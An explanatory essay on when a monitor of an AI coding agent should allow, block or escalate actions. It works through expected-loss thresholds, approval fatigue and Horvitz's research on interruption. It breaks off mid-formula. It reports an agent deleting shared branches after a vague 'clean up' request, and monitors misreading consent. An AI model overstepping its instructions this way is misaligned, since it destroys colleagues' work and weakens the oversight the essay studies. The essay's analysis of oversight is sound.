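# When a Monitored AI Agent Should Ask a Human: Expected-Value Interruption Policies and the Limits of Reviewer Attention

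## Background: assistants that interrupt and agents that ask permission

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Some actions are hard to undo, so whoever deploys an agent has to decide which actions a person should see before they happen. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's log of incidents with its coding agent, Claude Code. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches." A branch is a separate line of work on a program's code, and programmers keep some branches on their own machines and others on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, wrote a pattern to select some of them, and issued a command to delete those. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

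A monitor is software that decides what happens to that command before it runs. It may be a list of rules or a second language model, and it examines each proposed action and estimates its risk. The monitor can allow the action, which then runs without anyone looking at it. It can block the action, so the agent has to find another way or give up. Or it can escalate, pausing the action until a reviewer approves or rejects it. With a coding agent, the reviewer is usually the person who set the task, though a company could give the job to somebody else. Anthropic's settings for Claude Code offer the same options under the names allow, deny and ask. Anthropic wants its monitor to block the branch deletion because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible.

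A monitor that escalates every doubtful action can send a reviewer too many requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a developer who approves actions one at a time makes dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of a project. Each decision uses up some attention. The rest of the subject depends on whether a designer can treat that attention like any other limited resource and trade it against the risk of letting actions run unreviewed.

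### Weighing an action that may go wrong

The standard tool for this kind of trade-off is expected utility. A utility is a number for how much someone prefers an outcome, and an act's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who thinks rain is 60% likely and is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it is worth 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home is worth 0 if it rains and 10 if it stays dry, for an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Since 5 is more than 4, the walker should take the umbrella.

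If the values change slightly, to 2 for getting wet, 4 for carrying the umbrella, and 8 for a dry walk with free hands, the walker still ranks the outcomes in the same order. But leaving the umbrella now scores 4.4 against 4 for taking it, so the walker should now leave it. For a monitor, somebody therefore has to specify how much worse lost work is than an annoyed user, not just that it is worse.

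The following figures for the branch deletion are invented, with losses in minutes of people's work. The probability q that the deletion is harmful is 0.02. If a harmful deletion runs, the team loses L = 600 minutes restoring the work. If the monitor blocks a harmless one, the user loses B = 10 minutes doing it by hand. The direct loss c from one escalation is 1 minute. The expected loss is therefore 0.02 × 600 = 12 minutes for allowing the deletion, 0.98 × 10 = 9.8 minutes for blocking it, and 1 minute for escalating, provided that the reviewer always gives the right answer. So the monitor should ask. If q were 0.001, the expected loss from allowing the deletion would be 0.6 minutes, less than the minute it takes to ask, and the monitor should allow it without asking.

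The proviso about the reviewer is important, but the researchers who first used this sort of calculation in desktop software had little reason to worry about it, because of the kind of questions their users had to answer.

### The dispute over interface agents

Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft Research did that work in the 1990s, during a debate over whether software should take any initiative at all. One camp favoured direct manipulation, a term Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland coined in 1982 for interfaces in which users point at visible objects, and every action is quick, reversible and shows its effect immediately. The other camp favoured interface agents, programs that learn users' habits and act for them while they do something else. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory was the best-known advocate of interface agents.

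Shneiderman and Maes debated each other twice in 1997, the second time at CHI 97, a large conference on human-computer interaction. The conference's press release, *Software Agents Hotly Debated at Conference on Computers and Human Factors* (1997), illustrated the problem with the millions of video recorders blinking 12:00 because their owners found the clocks too hard to set. It also acknowledged that successful agents were still very rare.

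Maes's case centred on attention. In her position statement in Maes, Shneiderman and Miller's *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (1997), she argued that software and data were growing more complex while people's attention spans were limited, so direct manipulation would have to give way to some form of delegation. In the debates excerpted in Shneiderman and Maes's *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997), she compared an agent to a car mechanic. She didn't know how the mechanic would fix the car, and she didn't mind giving up control over the details as long as the job got done more or less satisfactorily.

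Shneiderman cared most about responsibility. He argued that people accept responsibility for what a system does when they can predict and control it. He doubted that software could work out what users intend from vague statements of their goals, and "clean up old branches" is a good example of the problem. He also asked agent builders to show users what was happening so that users could monitor and supervise the agents' performance.

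An audience member asked how the two positions applied to medical systems and cockpits, where mistakes matter. Maes answered that she had chosen to work on problems where an error does little harm, such as suggesting the wrong web page, because she thought it would be very hard to make agents that always do the right thing. That is still very hard, and an agent that can delete a team's shared work can do serious harm when it makes a mistake.

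Horvitz thought the choice between the camps was a false one. His alternative was the mixed-initiative interface, in which both the user and an automated assistant can start actions, and the assistant must judge when to step in. In her 1999 introduction to *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, by Allen, Horvitz and colleagues, Marti Hearst described the idea as a flexible strategy in which the human and the computer each contribute what they are best suited to at the most appropriate time.

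His group had already tried this in Lumiere, a help system they began in 1993. Lumiere estimated the probability that a user would welcome assistance and offered it only when that probability exceeded a threshold. Users could adjust the threshold with a slider that ran from "bother me less" to "bother me more." Microsoft used the group's method for working out what a user needed in the Office Assistant in Office '97, best known as an animated paperclip. But the Office team replaced the group's method for deciding when to interrupt with a fairly simple set of rules. Horvitz recalls in *Lumiere Project* that when the researchers heard of this plan, they worried it would distract people.

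### The principles that bear on escalation

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) set out twelve principles for software of this kind. Its running example was LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email and calendar program Outlook. When the user opened a message, LookOut used its text to estimate the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar with its best guess filled in, depending on how that probability compared with thresholds computed from utilities.

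Two 2026 papers on when an agent should check with a person, *When Should AI Agents Ask?* and *DelegationBench*, still cite the 1999 paper. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) calls the mixed-initiative treatment of timing the sharpest early statement of the problem of when a system should act, and *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (2026) notes that mixed-initiative principles increasingly appear in the oversight of AI systems. Several of the twelve principles apply almost directly to escalation, though not all are relevant to it (one concerns good manners).

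Horvitz's most basic advice was to represent uncertainty about the user's goals and make use of it, because software often has too little evidence to tell what a person wants. The branch deletion went wrong because of this uncertainty. The command did what the agent intended, but it was unclear what the user had meant. Monitors also misread users. When Anthropic reviewed dangerous actions that its monitor had let pass, it found that in most cases the monitor had recognised the danger but wrongly believed the user had consented. A user had said something like "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code), and the monitor took that as permission to overwrite the project's history.

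Given a probability, the assistant should act only when acting has a higher expected value for the user than leaving things alone. These values depend on context, especially the user's attention. An unwanted offer of help is more disruptive when someone is deep in another task, so Horvitz wanted assistants to model attention and to consider waiting for a better moment. Waiting does little harm when the assistant handles email, but it can waste a lot of time when an agent has an action on hold, because the agent may have nothing useful to do until the reviewer comes back.

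Asking is also an action with an expected value. Horvitz recommended using dialogue to resolve key uncertainties, weighed against the disruption of bothering the user needlessly. The restriction to key uncertainties matters because a question wastes the reviewer's attention if the monitor would allow the action whatever the reviewer replied.

Some guesses will be bad however carefully the software weighs them, so the design should limit the harm they do. If a user ignored LookOut's question, the assistant waited a while, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. This worked because the user could always open the calendar by hand. When an agent escalates an action such as a deletion, however, the designer must have decided in advance whether the action runs if nobody answers. Leaving it on hold blocks the action and stalls the task. Anthropic limits the disruption from wrong blocks by returning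 the refusal to the agent with a reason, so that the agent can look for a safer route. A wrong block then usually requires only a single retry.

Horvitz also argued for doing less, but doing it correctly, when uncertainty is high. When LookOut could not find a specific day and time in a message, it showed the user the relevant week and left the rest to them. A coding agent could similarly delete only the branches on the user's own machine, or print a list of the shared ones and stop. It is easy to overlook this option when the choice is to allow, block or escalate, because all three take the proposed action as given.

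LookOut also learned by observation. It recorded which messages led the user to open the calendar soon afterwards and used this to improve its estimates. This was good evidence, since people opened the calendar for their own reasons. A monitor could learn from a reviewer's past approvals in much the same way, but an approval is weaker evidence. If the reviewer clicked without reading, the monitor learns to allow actions that nobody examined. Anthropic found a comparable error, in which the monitor treated the approval of one earlier action as consent to a similar one.

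### Asking what someone wants and asking someone to check

LookOut asked users whether they wanted to schedule something, and they knew the answer. People do mishear questions and change their minds, but nobody was in a better position to answer, and for practical purposes a "yes" settled the matter. Horvitz's model reflects this by including one utility for asking a user who has the goal and another for asking a user who doesn't, but none for a user who gives the wrong answer. That omission seems reasonable for a calendar assistant.

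A reviewer must instead judge whether an action is safe, which depends on external facts. A colleague may have unfinished work on one of the branches, or the pattern may match more branches than anyone intended. The reviewer may not know these facts, may not check them, or may check and get them wrong.

Both questions can come up over the same command. The agent might ask "Did you mean the branches on the shared server too?" to find out what the user wants. It might also ask "May I run this command?", which is meant to get the user to check the command. The user can easily mistake the second question for the first, think *yes, I do want the branches cleaned up*, and approve a command that they haven't read.

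Agents ask both kinds of question in practice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify the reasons why Claude Code stops and hands control back to the user. The most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35%). Others included clarifying a vague or incomplete request (13%) and getting approval before taking an action (11%).

People seem to respond differently to questions about their own wishes than to requests to verify something. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a particular action. That is roughly what one would expect if people engage with the first kind of question and approve the second with little scrutiny. It's weak evidence on its own, because most permission requests are for harmless commands and a perfectly careful reviewer would approve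 nearly all of them. Anthropic's test with a planted dangerous command, which only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers rejected, is stronger evidence. The decline in scrutiny when a person has to approve many actions is usually called approval fatigue, a term that covers several distinct causes.

If the reviewer in the earlier branch deletion example approves everything, escalating takes a minute of attention and prevents none of the 12 minutes of expected damage, for a total expected loss of 13 minutes. That is worse than letting the deletion run without asking, and blocking it becomes the best option, at 9.8 minutes.

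## How LookOut chose between acting, asking and doing nothing

LookOut's version of the calculation is the simplest because LookOut could take its users' answers at face value. Its text classifier estimated p(G|E), the probability that the user had the goal G of scheduling something or looking at the calendar, given the evidence E in the message. Horvitz trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of which were relevant to the calendar.

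An even split is convenient for training, but in most people's inboxes, fewer than half the emails are about meetings. A classifier trained on an evenly split sample will tend to overestimate p(G|E) in ordinary use unless somebody corrects for it. LookOut partly corrected for this by continuing to collect examples from its user's own email. The problem is worse for people who build monitors, because harmful actions are much rarer than emails about meetings.

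### When acting becomes worthwhile

LookOut also needed a value for each outcome, which Horvitz scored from 0 to 1. He wrote u(A,G) for the utility of acting (A) when the user has the goal (G). The symbol ¬ means "not", so u(A,¬G) is the utility of opening a calendar that the user didn't want, and u(¬A,G) is the utility of doing nothing for a user who did want it. The figures below are invented. The last row, for asking (D, for dialogue), is used later.

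| | User wants the calendar (G) | User doesn't want it (¬G) |
|---|---|---|
| LookOut opens it (A) | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| LookOut does nothing (¬A) | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| LookOut asks (D) | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Writing p for p(G|E), the expected utilities of acting and of doing nothing are:

eu(A) = p · u(A,G) + (1 − p) · u(A,¬G)

eu(¬A) = p · u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) · u(¬A,¬G)

Plotted against p, each of these is a straight line. Doing nothing is better at p = 0, when the user certainly doesn't want the calendar, and acting is better at p = 1. The lines cross somewhere in between, at a probability Horvitz called p*. To find it, set the two expressions equal and collect the terms:

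p · [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)] = (1 − p) · [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)]

The left side is the expected benefit of acting for a user who wants it, and the right side is the expected harm of acting for a user who doesn't. Solving for p gives:

p* = [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] / {[u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] + [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)]}

With the figures in the table, the harm of an unwanted calendar is 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 and the benefit of a wanted one is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4. So p* = 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.6, and LookOut should open the calendar only when the probability that the user wants it is above 60%.

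Doctors have the same formula for deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, credit it to Pauker and Kassirer and write it as 1 / (1 + benefit/harm), which shows that the threshold depends only on the ratio of benefit to harm. If the benefit of treating a sick patient is 19 times the harm of treating a healthy one, the doctor should treat whenever the probability of disease is above 5%.

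### How a question creates two thresholds

Horvitz gave asking its own line on the graph:

eu(D) = p · u(D,G) + (1 − p) · u(D,¬G)

A question is usually less annoying than an unwanted calendar window covering the user's work, but slightly worse than opening the calendar straight away when the user wants it. The line for asking therefore starts above the line for acting and ends below it.

With the table's figures, doing nothing is worth 1 − 0.4p, asking is worth 0.8 + 0.1p, and acting is worth 0.4 + 0.6p. Asking becomes better than doing nothing when p passes 0.4, and acting becomes better than asking when p passes 0.8. LookOut should therefore do nothing below 0.4, ask between 0.4 and 0.8, and open the calendar above 0.8. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) explains a similar pair of thresholds for a doctor who can order a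 test. Below the lower threshold the test isn't worth doing, and above the upper one the patient should be treated without testing. Medical tests can be wrong, though, so the doctors' formulas include the test's accuracy.

The old threshold of 0.6 now falls inside the range where LookOut asks. At 0.6, asking is worth 0.86, while acting and doing nothing are each worth 0.76, so asking gains 0.1. If asking were worth over 0.1 less, whatever the user wanted, its line would pass below the point where the other two lines cross, and LookOut should never ask.

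### Busy users and rushed users

If the user is deep in another task and u(A,¬G) drops from 0.4 to 0.1, p* rises from 0.6 to 0.69, and LookOut should not act without asking unless the probability that the user wants the calendar is above 0.875. But a question also interrupts a busy user. If the utility of asking falls to 0.8 for a user who wants the calendar and 0.6 for one who doesn't, LookOut should ask only when the probability is between 0.67 and 0.71, and do nothing in most of the cases where it used to ask.

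Being rushed has the opposite effect on p*. Horvitz reasoned that a user in a hurry loses more by not getting help, which lowers u(¬A,G) and justifies acting on weaker evidence. If that utility falls from 0.6 to 0.2 in the original table, p* falls to 0.43. A developer with a deadline in an hour is both busy and rushed, so it isn't obvious which way their thresholds should move.

LookOut also timed its offers of help. Horvitz measured how long several users spent on a message before opening the calendar themselves, and found that the time rose with message length along an S-shaped curve. LookOut therefore waited longer when the message was longer. This was a fairly crude way to judge attention, and Horvitz's group later used the person's state of attention to estimate how disruptive an interruption would be.

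### Thresholds that people set by hand

Users who didn't like LookOut's defaults could enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz noted that a threshold chosen this way still implies a set of utilities.

A threshold for acting implies a ratio between the harms of the two possible errors. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would agree to a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. At that threshold the odds against cancer are 80 to 20, so he is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

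People may not agree with the ratio of harms that their stated threshold implies. De Rooij and colleagues reviewed studies that asked health workers how likely tuberculosis would have to be before they treated a patient, and compared the answers with thresholds calculated from the harms of the disease and the treatment. In a study of 28 people in Rwanda, the stated threshold was 52.5% and the calculated ones ranged from 2.7% to 11.9%. Among 242 people in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, the stated threshold was 25% and the calculated ones ranged from 2.0% to 5.9%. A threshold of 25% implies that missing a case is three times as bad as treating somebody needlessly, and a threshold of 2.5% implies that it is 39 times as bad.

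The gap may exist because clinicians mind harm they cause more than harm they fail to prevent. When the Rwandan researchers included cost and regret in the calculation, the threshold rose from 2.8% to 11.9%, but most of the gap remained. It's unclear whether the clinicians misjudged the trade-off or the formula omitted something they were right to care about. Either way, a designer who picks a monitor's threshold by intuition could easily be off by a factor of ten from the one their own estimates support.

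### The same calculation for an agent's action

For a monitor, counting losses is simpler than counting utilities. The probability is now q, the chance of harm, so the order of the options reverses. The monitor allows an action when q is low and blocks it when q is high.

As with the branch deletion, the expected loss is qL for allowing the action, (1 − q)B for blocking it, and only c for escalating it to a reviewer who is always right.

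Escalating is better than allowing when c < qL, which means q > c/L. It is better than blocking when c < (1 − q)B, which means q < 1 − c/B. So the monitor should escalate when q lies between c/L and 1 − c/B.

For illustration, if L = 1000, B = 20 and c = 1, the lower threshold is 1/1000 = 0.001 and the upper threshold is 1 − 1/20 = 0.95.

| Probability of harm (q) | Allow | Block | Escalate | Best option |
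|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.5 | 20.0 | 1 | Allow |
| 0.02 | 20 | 19.6 | 1 | Escalate |
| 0.5 | 500 | 10 | 1 | Escalate |
| 0.97 | 970 | 0.6 | 1 | Block |

This is a very wide band. With no reviewer available, the monitor would switch from allowing to blocking at q = B/(L + B), or about 0.02, where its expected loss would be about 19.6. Asking the reviewer removes that loss and adds a loss of 1, and would still be worthwhile if it added 15. The band is so wide because the formula is based on such a good reviewer.

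This rule works for any number of options. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) states the same rule for software that makes predictions, which should choose the prediction with the lowest expected cost.

Recent work on AI agents arrives at the same lower threshold. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that an agent judging its own work should act only if its probability of being right is at least 1 − c/L, or equivalently, if its probability of error is at most c/L. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) considers a junior agent that can hand its task to a senior one, and adds the cost of the remaining work. If the senior agent is always right and the task is nearly finished, the threshold is again 1 − c/L. It is higher earlier in the task, because handing over also saves the junior agent the rest of the work.

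### How much depends on the estimate of L

The lower threshold is c/L, so a tenfold error in L changes it by a factor of ten. If L is 100 instead of 1000, the monitor should start asking at a probability of 0.01, and if L is 10,000, it should start at 0.0001. The upper threshold doesn't move, since it marks only the choice between asking and blocking. But most actions an agent proposes in ordinary work are very unlikely to do harm, so the lower threshold largely determines how many requests the reviewer gets.

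L is hardest to estimate for the actions where it matters most. A team that has restored a few deleted branches has some idea how long that takes. Hardly any team has repeatedly dealt with an agent leaking a customer database or wiping the only copy of something, yet a few such disasters can account for most of the average loss.

Ordinary logs don't help much either. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's internal traffic contains too few of the rare dangerous cases, so the company's researchers tested their automated reviewer partly on synthetic ones. Such tests can measure how many of the planted dangers a monitor catches, but not how often such dangers come up in real use or how much damage they would do.

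Overestimating L looks safer than underestimating it. Suppose the true L is 10,000 and the designer uses 1000. The monitor will allow an action with q just under 0.001, for an expected loss of nearly 10, when asking would have lost only 1. If the true L is 1000 and the designer uses 10,000, the monitor will sometimes lose 1 by asking in order to avoid an expected loss of 0.1. The worst avoidable loss per action is therefore about 9 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. However, far more actions may have a very low q, so the needless questions could still add up to a larger total loss. This calculation also uses a loss of 1 for each extra question, however many the reviewer has already answered.

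Errors in q matter just as much, because the loss from allowing an action is q multiplied by L. Probability estimates are well calibrated if, for example, about 2% of the actions rated at 2% turn out to be harmful. In *NEXUS*, Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026) adjusted their monitor's risk scores with Platt scaling, a standard method for turning a classifier's raw scores into probabilities. This cut the average gap between predicted and actual rates to 0.013, which is good enough for many purposes but is thirteen times the lower threshold in the example above. The gap may be smaller for low scores, but the 60 examples they used for the adjustment are far too few to tell. If one action in a thousand is harmful, someone would have to label several thousand actions to find a handful of harmful ones.

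Some designers avoid estimating L by using a rule. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends escalating whenever the agent's chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or its cost exceeds a budget. For irreversible actions, this amounts to setting the lower threshold to zero, as though L were infinite. This sensibly guards against badly underestimating L, but deleting files counts as irreversible under the rule, and programmers often delete unimportant files. One test command in Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) deletes a folder of downloaded code that the programmer can download again. To exempt such commands, the designer still has to judge roughly how bad the loss would be.

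### The cost ratio behind a fixed cut-off

Many monitors give each action a risk score and escalate or block any action that scores above a fixed cut-off. If the score is the probability that an action is harmful, and the monitor asks a human about actions above the cut-off, then a cut-off of t implies that a harmful action is 1/t times as bad as a question. For example, a cut-off of 0.001 implies that it is a thousand times as bad. Using the same cut-off for every action also implies that a bad edit to a text file does as much damage as deleting a database.

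Often the score isn't a probability. *Add guardian approval MVP* describes the first version of an automated reviewer for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The reviewer approved actions only when their risk score was below 80. The 80 was presumably a point on a scale of seriousness, so it can't be used as q in the formula. If it had meant an 80% chance of harm, the reviewer would have approved actions that would probably do damage. Approving those actions rather than refusing them would make sense only if a harmful action were a quarter as bad as a needless refusal, which presumably nobody at OpenAI believed.

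If a score already mixes likelihood with seriousness, multiplying it by L counts the seriousness twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn about a similar mistake in medicine. The classic formula requires the probability of disease to be independent of the value of the outcomes, and doctors break this condition when they define a disease by the event that the treatment is supposed to prevent.

Meta's system for approving low-risk code changes without the usual review ranks changes by risk. According to *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026), changes written by people qualify only if they are among the least risky 5%. The figure is 20% for most changes by AI and other automated tools, and 50% for those from an approved list of automated procedures. Each organisation within Meta can set its own cut-offs according to how much risk it will accept. Ranking lets managers predict how much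 reviewing will be left. But a rank doesn't show how likely the qualifying changes are to cause an incident, so an organisation that picks 20% may not know how much risk it has accepted.

In tests on 125 coding actions, Turan set the loss from allowing the worst actions at 50 times the loss from a false alarm, and escalating almost everything gave the lowest loss. Turan points out that a lower ratio would change this result. The choice of actions also matters, since Turan deliberately picked hard cases and judged that two thirds of them needed approval or blocking. With those labels and losses, the average loss per action is about 14.5 if everything is allowed and about 0.6 if everything is escalated. The gap would be much smaller in ordinary work, where most actions are harmless.

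Even when designers assign a numerical penalty to each action, those penalties may not determine what the monitor does. NEXUS can allow a plan, block it, ask the user to confirm it, or send it back to the agent for revision. Hossain and colleagues assigned a penalty of 0.1 to revision, 0.3 to confirmation and 1 to blocking, with further penalties for allowing an unsafe plan and for not allowing a safe one. Under this scoring, revision prevents harm as well as confirmation and blocking do and always has a lower penalty, so a monitor that only minimised the total penalty would never ask or block. NEXUS does both because hand-written rules make many of its decisions, and the researchers chose its cut-offs of 0.70 and 0.75 using a set of labelled examples.

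A language model that decides for itself when to ask also implicitly treats an error as some number of times worse than a question, and its developers may never have chosen that ratio. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models tasks such as predicting whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, and told them how accurate a simple prediction rule was in similar cases. Each model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the stated accuracy was about 53%, which implies that it treated an error as roughly twice as bad as a question. For GPT-5-nano, from the same family, the figure was 91%, which implies a ratio of about eleven. Two other models were so cautious that the estimated accuracy at which they would escalate half the time was above 100%, which no ratio can explain.

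The arithmetic itself was easy to teach. After the researchers trained one small model to work through the expected costs step by step, it chose correctly in almost every case, including on a task it hadn't trained on. When they removed the note about accuracy, the model made up its own figures and its score fell to about 84%.

### What the band takes for granted

Even with perfect values for q and L, the band from c/L to 1 − c/B depends on the reviewer always answering correctly and on c being the same for every request, whether the reviewer is idle or in the middle of difficult work. Both assumptions were much safer for LookOut than they are for a monitor.

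Finally, the formula treats each request as independent of the last. LookOut's users could say "no" to one offer of help and still know whether they wanted the next. If reviewers were like that, the right policy for one action would also be right for a thousand in a row. If 300 of the thousand fell inside the band, the monitor should send the reviewer all 300, for a total loss of 300, and the last answer would be as good as the first.

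## What an interruption costs and when to deliver it

In *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (1999), Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel let the cost of an interruption, which was a fixed c in the earlier formula, vary with what the person was doing, and weighed it against what the person would lose by getting the information later. Their main example was email. The dollar figures in the worked examples below are invented.

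### The net value of an alert

Software can't observe attention directly, so the model lists possible states, such as focused writing, browsing or a meeting in the office, and estimates the probability of each. The evidence includes the person's calendar, the time of day, sounds in the room, and keyboard and mouse activity. The expected cost of interruption, which the paper calls the expected cost of alerting (ECA), is the average over those states:

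ECA = Σ C(A,Fⱼ) · p(Fⱼ|E)

The expected cost of an alert (ECA) is the sum, over the states a person might be in, of C(A,Fⱼ), the cost of alert A to someone in state Fⱼ, times p(Fⱼ|E), the probability of that state given the evidence E. Suppose there is a 75% chance that a woman is concentrating, in which case an alert costs her $5, and a 25% chance that she is browsing, in which case it costs $1. The ECA is 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 1 = $4. An alert window that covers her work until she closes it costs more than one that fades by itself.

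Waiting also has a cost. The model sorts messages into classes of urgency, each of which loses value at a constant rate. If a message has a 40% chance of being urgent and losing $1.10 a minute, and a 60% chance of being routine and losing $0.10 a minute, its expected loss is $0.50 a minute. Multiplying this rate by the delay gives the expected cost of delayed review:

ECDR = (t − t₀) · Σ C(Hᵢ) · p(Hᵢ|E)

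Here t₀ is when the message arrives, t is when the person reads it, and C(Hᵢ) is the rate of loss for urgency class Hᵢ. The constant rate is a simplification, since news about a meeting, for example, may lose value quickly until the meeting and slowly afterwards.

Horvitz and colleagues estimated urgency with a text classifier that used features such as the sender and phrases like "as soon as possible". Its estimates correlated well (0.9) with urgency ratings of 200 messages, but one of the researchers made all of those ratings.

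The woman will eventually check her inbox without an alert, so an alert only prevents the loss between now and then. If she would next check in 20 minutes, alerting her now saves 20 × $0.50 = $10, or a net $6 after subtracting the $4 cost of interrupting her. The software should send an alert whenever the net value is positive, which here means whenever she wouldn't otherwise check for more than eight minutes.

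Many people check more often than that. For *Notifications and Awareness* (2010), Iqbal and Horvitz had 20 Microsoft employees turn off their email alerts for a week. The employees still opened Outlook about 19 times an hour, down from 22 the week before. If someone checked every three minutes, the message would lose only about $1.50 of its value before they saw it, so an alert that costs $4 wouldn't be worthwhile.

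But the alerts may affect how often people check. Without them, 12 of the employees opened Outlook 41% less often on average, and the other eight opened it 131% more often. Some of this split is probably ordinary week-to-week variation, though 13 of the 18 people who answered the question afterwards thought their habits had changed. Seventeen of 18 wanted their alerts back, even though some believed they had got more done without them.

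Putting several messages into one alert can make an interruption worthwhile when no single message would. Suppose three messages would each gain $2 from an immediate alert. None justifies a $4 interruption, but if one alert listing all three costs $5, it has a net value of 3 × $2 − $5 = $1. This calculation assumes the messages have independent value. If all three are about the same meeting, reading one may make the others nearly worthless, in which case the $6 total is too high.

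The group's later Notification Platform, which Horvitz, Kadie and colleagues describe in *Models of Attention in Computing and Communication* (2003), also chose how to deliver each message. It calculated a net dollar value for each device and style of alert, allowing for information lost on a small screen and the chance that the alert wouldn't reach the person, then chose the option with the highest value. An alert wasn't worth sending when the cost of disruption exceeded the value of the information.

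### Asking people what their attention is worth

The platform needed a price for each kind of interruption. In *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (2003), Horvitz and Apacible asked people how many dollars they would pay to avoid an interruption in each state of attention. They report that people were comfortable answering. But nobody had to pay, and as with the doctors' treatment thresholds, the amounts they stated may not match how they would trade off the actual outcomes.

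The software also had to recognise which state someone was in, so the researchers built the Interruption Workbench, which recorded a person's computer activity, calendar, nearby conversation and head position, and filmed over their shoulder. The person later watched the video and labelled the cost of interruption during each stretch as low, medium or high. The software learned to predict these labels from the recorded events.

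Two people each supplied five hours of data, and researchers trained a model for each. The first person's model identified the correct level 73% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the most common level. The second person's model was right 64% of the time, compared with 37% for the same guessing strategy. When the researchers swapped the models, accuracy fell to 28% and 32%, below what guessing the most common level achieved. A single model trained on three people's data did better than the swapped models, with accuracies of 55% and 66% for the original two people.

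These tests were probably too easy. The researchers cut the recordings into two-second segments and chose 15% of them at random for testing. The first person changed state only 202 times in 9,384 segments, so most test segments were seconds away from a training segment with the same label. Testing on recordings from a different day would have been harder.

Watching five hours of video of yourself is also demanding. *BusyBody* (Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, 2004) replaced the video with a pop-up window, accompanied by soft harp music, in which the user clicked "Busy" or "Not Busy". If the user didn't respond within a minute, the window disappeared, and the researchers counted them as busy if they had been using the computer or talking.

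Four people used BusyBody for several weeks, and each supplied 470 to 2,365 training cases. Its accuracy ranged from 70% to 87%. One participant priced an interruption at $1 when busy and $0 when free, so a 60% chance of being busy gave an expected cost of $0.60.

Those accuracies are hard to judge without knowing how often the participants were busy. In *Experience Sampling for Building Predictive User Models* (2008), Kapoor and Horvitz tested four ways of timing BusyBody's questions on 37 people over two weeks. For the nine people it asked at random times, an average of 73% of answers were "Busy", but the models' accuracy averaged only 66%. Always guessing "Busy" might have done better, although the 66% includes the first days, when the models had little data.

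Participants were supposed to click "Busy" only if they wouldn't stop to review an alert even if they knew it contained urgent information. If they followed this instruction, they would have ignored urgent alerts during much of the working day. This should worry a company that relies on employees to respond quickly to a dangerous agent.

BusyBody also had to decide whether its own questions were worth the interruption. The most successful method asked only when the expected improvement in its predictions outweighed an assumed cost of $2 for interrupting a busy user or $1 for a free one. It also set aside old answers that no longer seemed relevant. This method asked 4.65 questions a day, compared with 21.35 for random timing, and its 70% accuracy was slightly higher. Users rated its annoyance at 4.9 out of 10, compared with 7.4 for random timing, even though everybody also received two random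 questions an hour for testing.

Assigning penalties to interruptions explains only part of this improvement. Another version used the same penalties but kept all its old answers, and it asked roughly 16 questions a day.

### Waiting for a free moment

If someone is busy but will soon be free, the software can wait to deliver a message. Under bounded deferral, it holds the message until the person is free or a set time limit passes, whichever comes first. The message interrupts them only if they are still busy at the limit.

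In *Balancing Awareness and Interruption* (2005), Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani studied 113 colleagues who had written rules defining when they were busy, based on their computer activity and whether anyone was talking nearby. Over three working days, the researchers recorded 4,803 busy spells that lasted 43 seconds on average. Most ended within one or two minutes.

They then used a week of logs from two people to work out how bounded deferral would have affected those people's email alerts. With a four-minute limit, alerts arriving at busy times would have fallen from 20 to 4 for one person and from 80 to 0 for the other.

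The expected wait is longer than these averages suggest, because a message is more likely to arrive during a long busy spell than a short one. The Interruption Workbench study halved the average spell for each of its two people, from 21 seconds to 11 and from 202 to 101. But if messages arrive at random, the average remaining wait is (mean² + standard deviation²) / (2 × mean). For the 113 employees, whose spells had a standard deviation of 52 seconds, that is about 53 seconds rather than the 22 given by halving, which is still a short wait for an email.

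The rules would cause a bigger problem if they ended a busy spell too soon. A rule based on applications may count someone as free when they leave a report for a few seconds to look something up in a browser, even though they are still thinking about the report. So the 43-second average may partly measure how often people switch windows.

The best limit depends on how quickly the message loses value and how soon the person is likely to be free. In *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, Achloptas and Horvitz write f(t) for the loss from waiting until time t, g(t) for the probability that the person is still busy then, and c for the cost of interrupting them. The expected total cost of setting the limit at t is:

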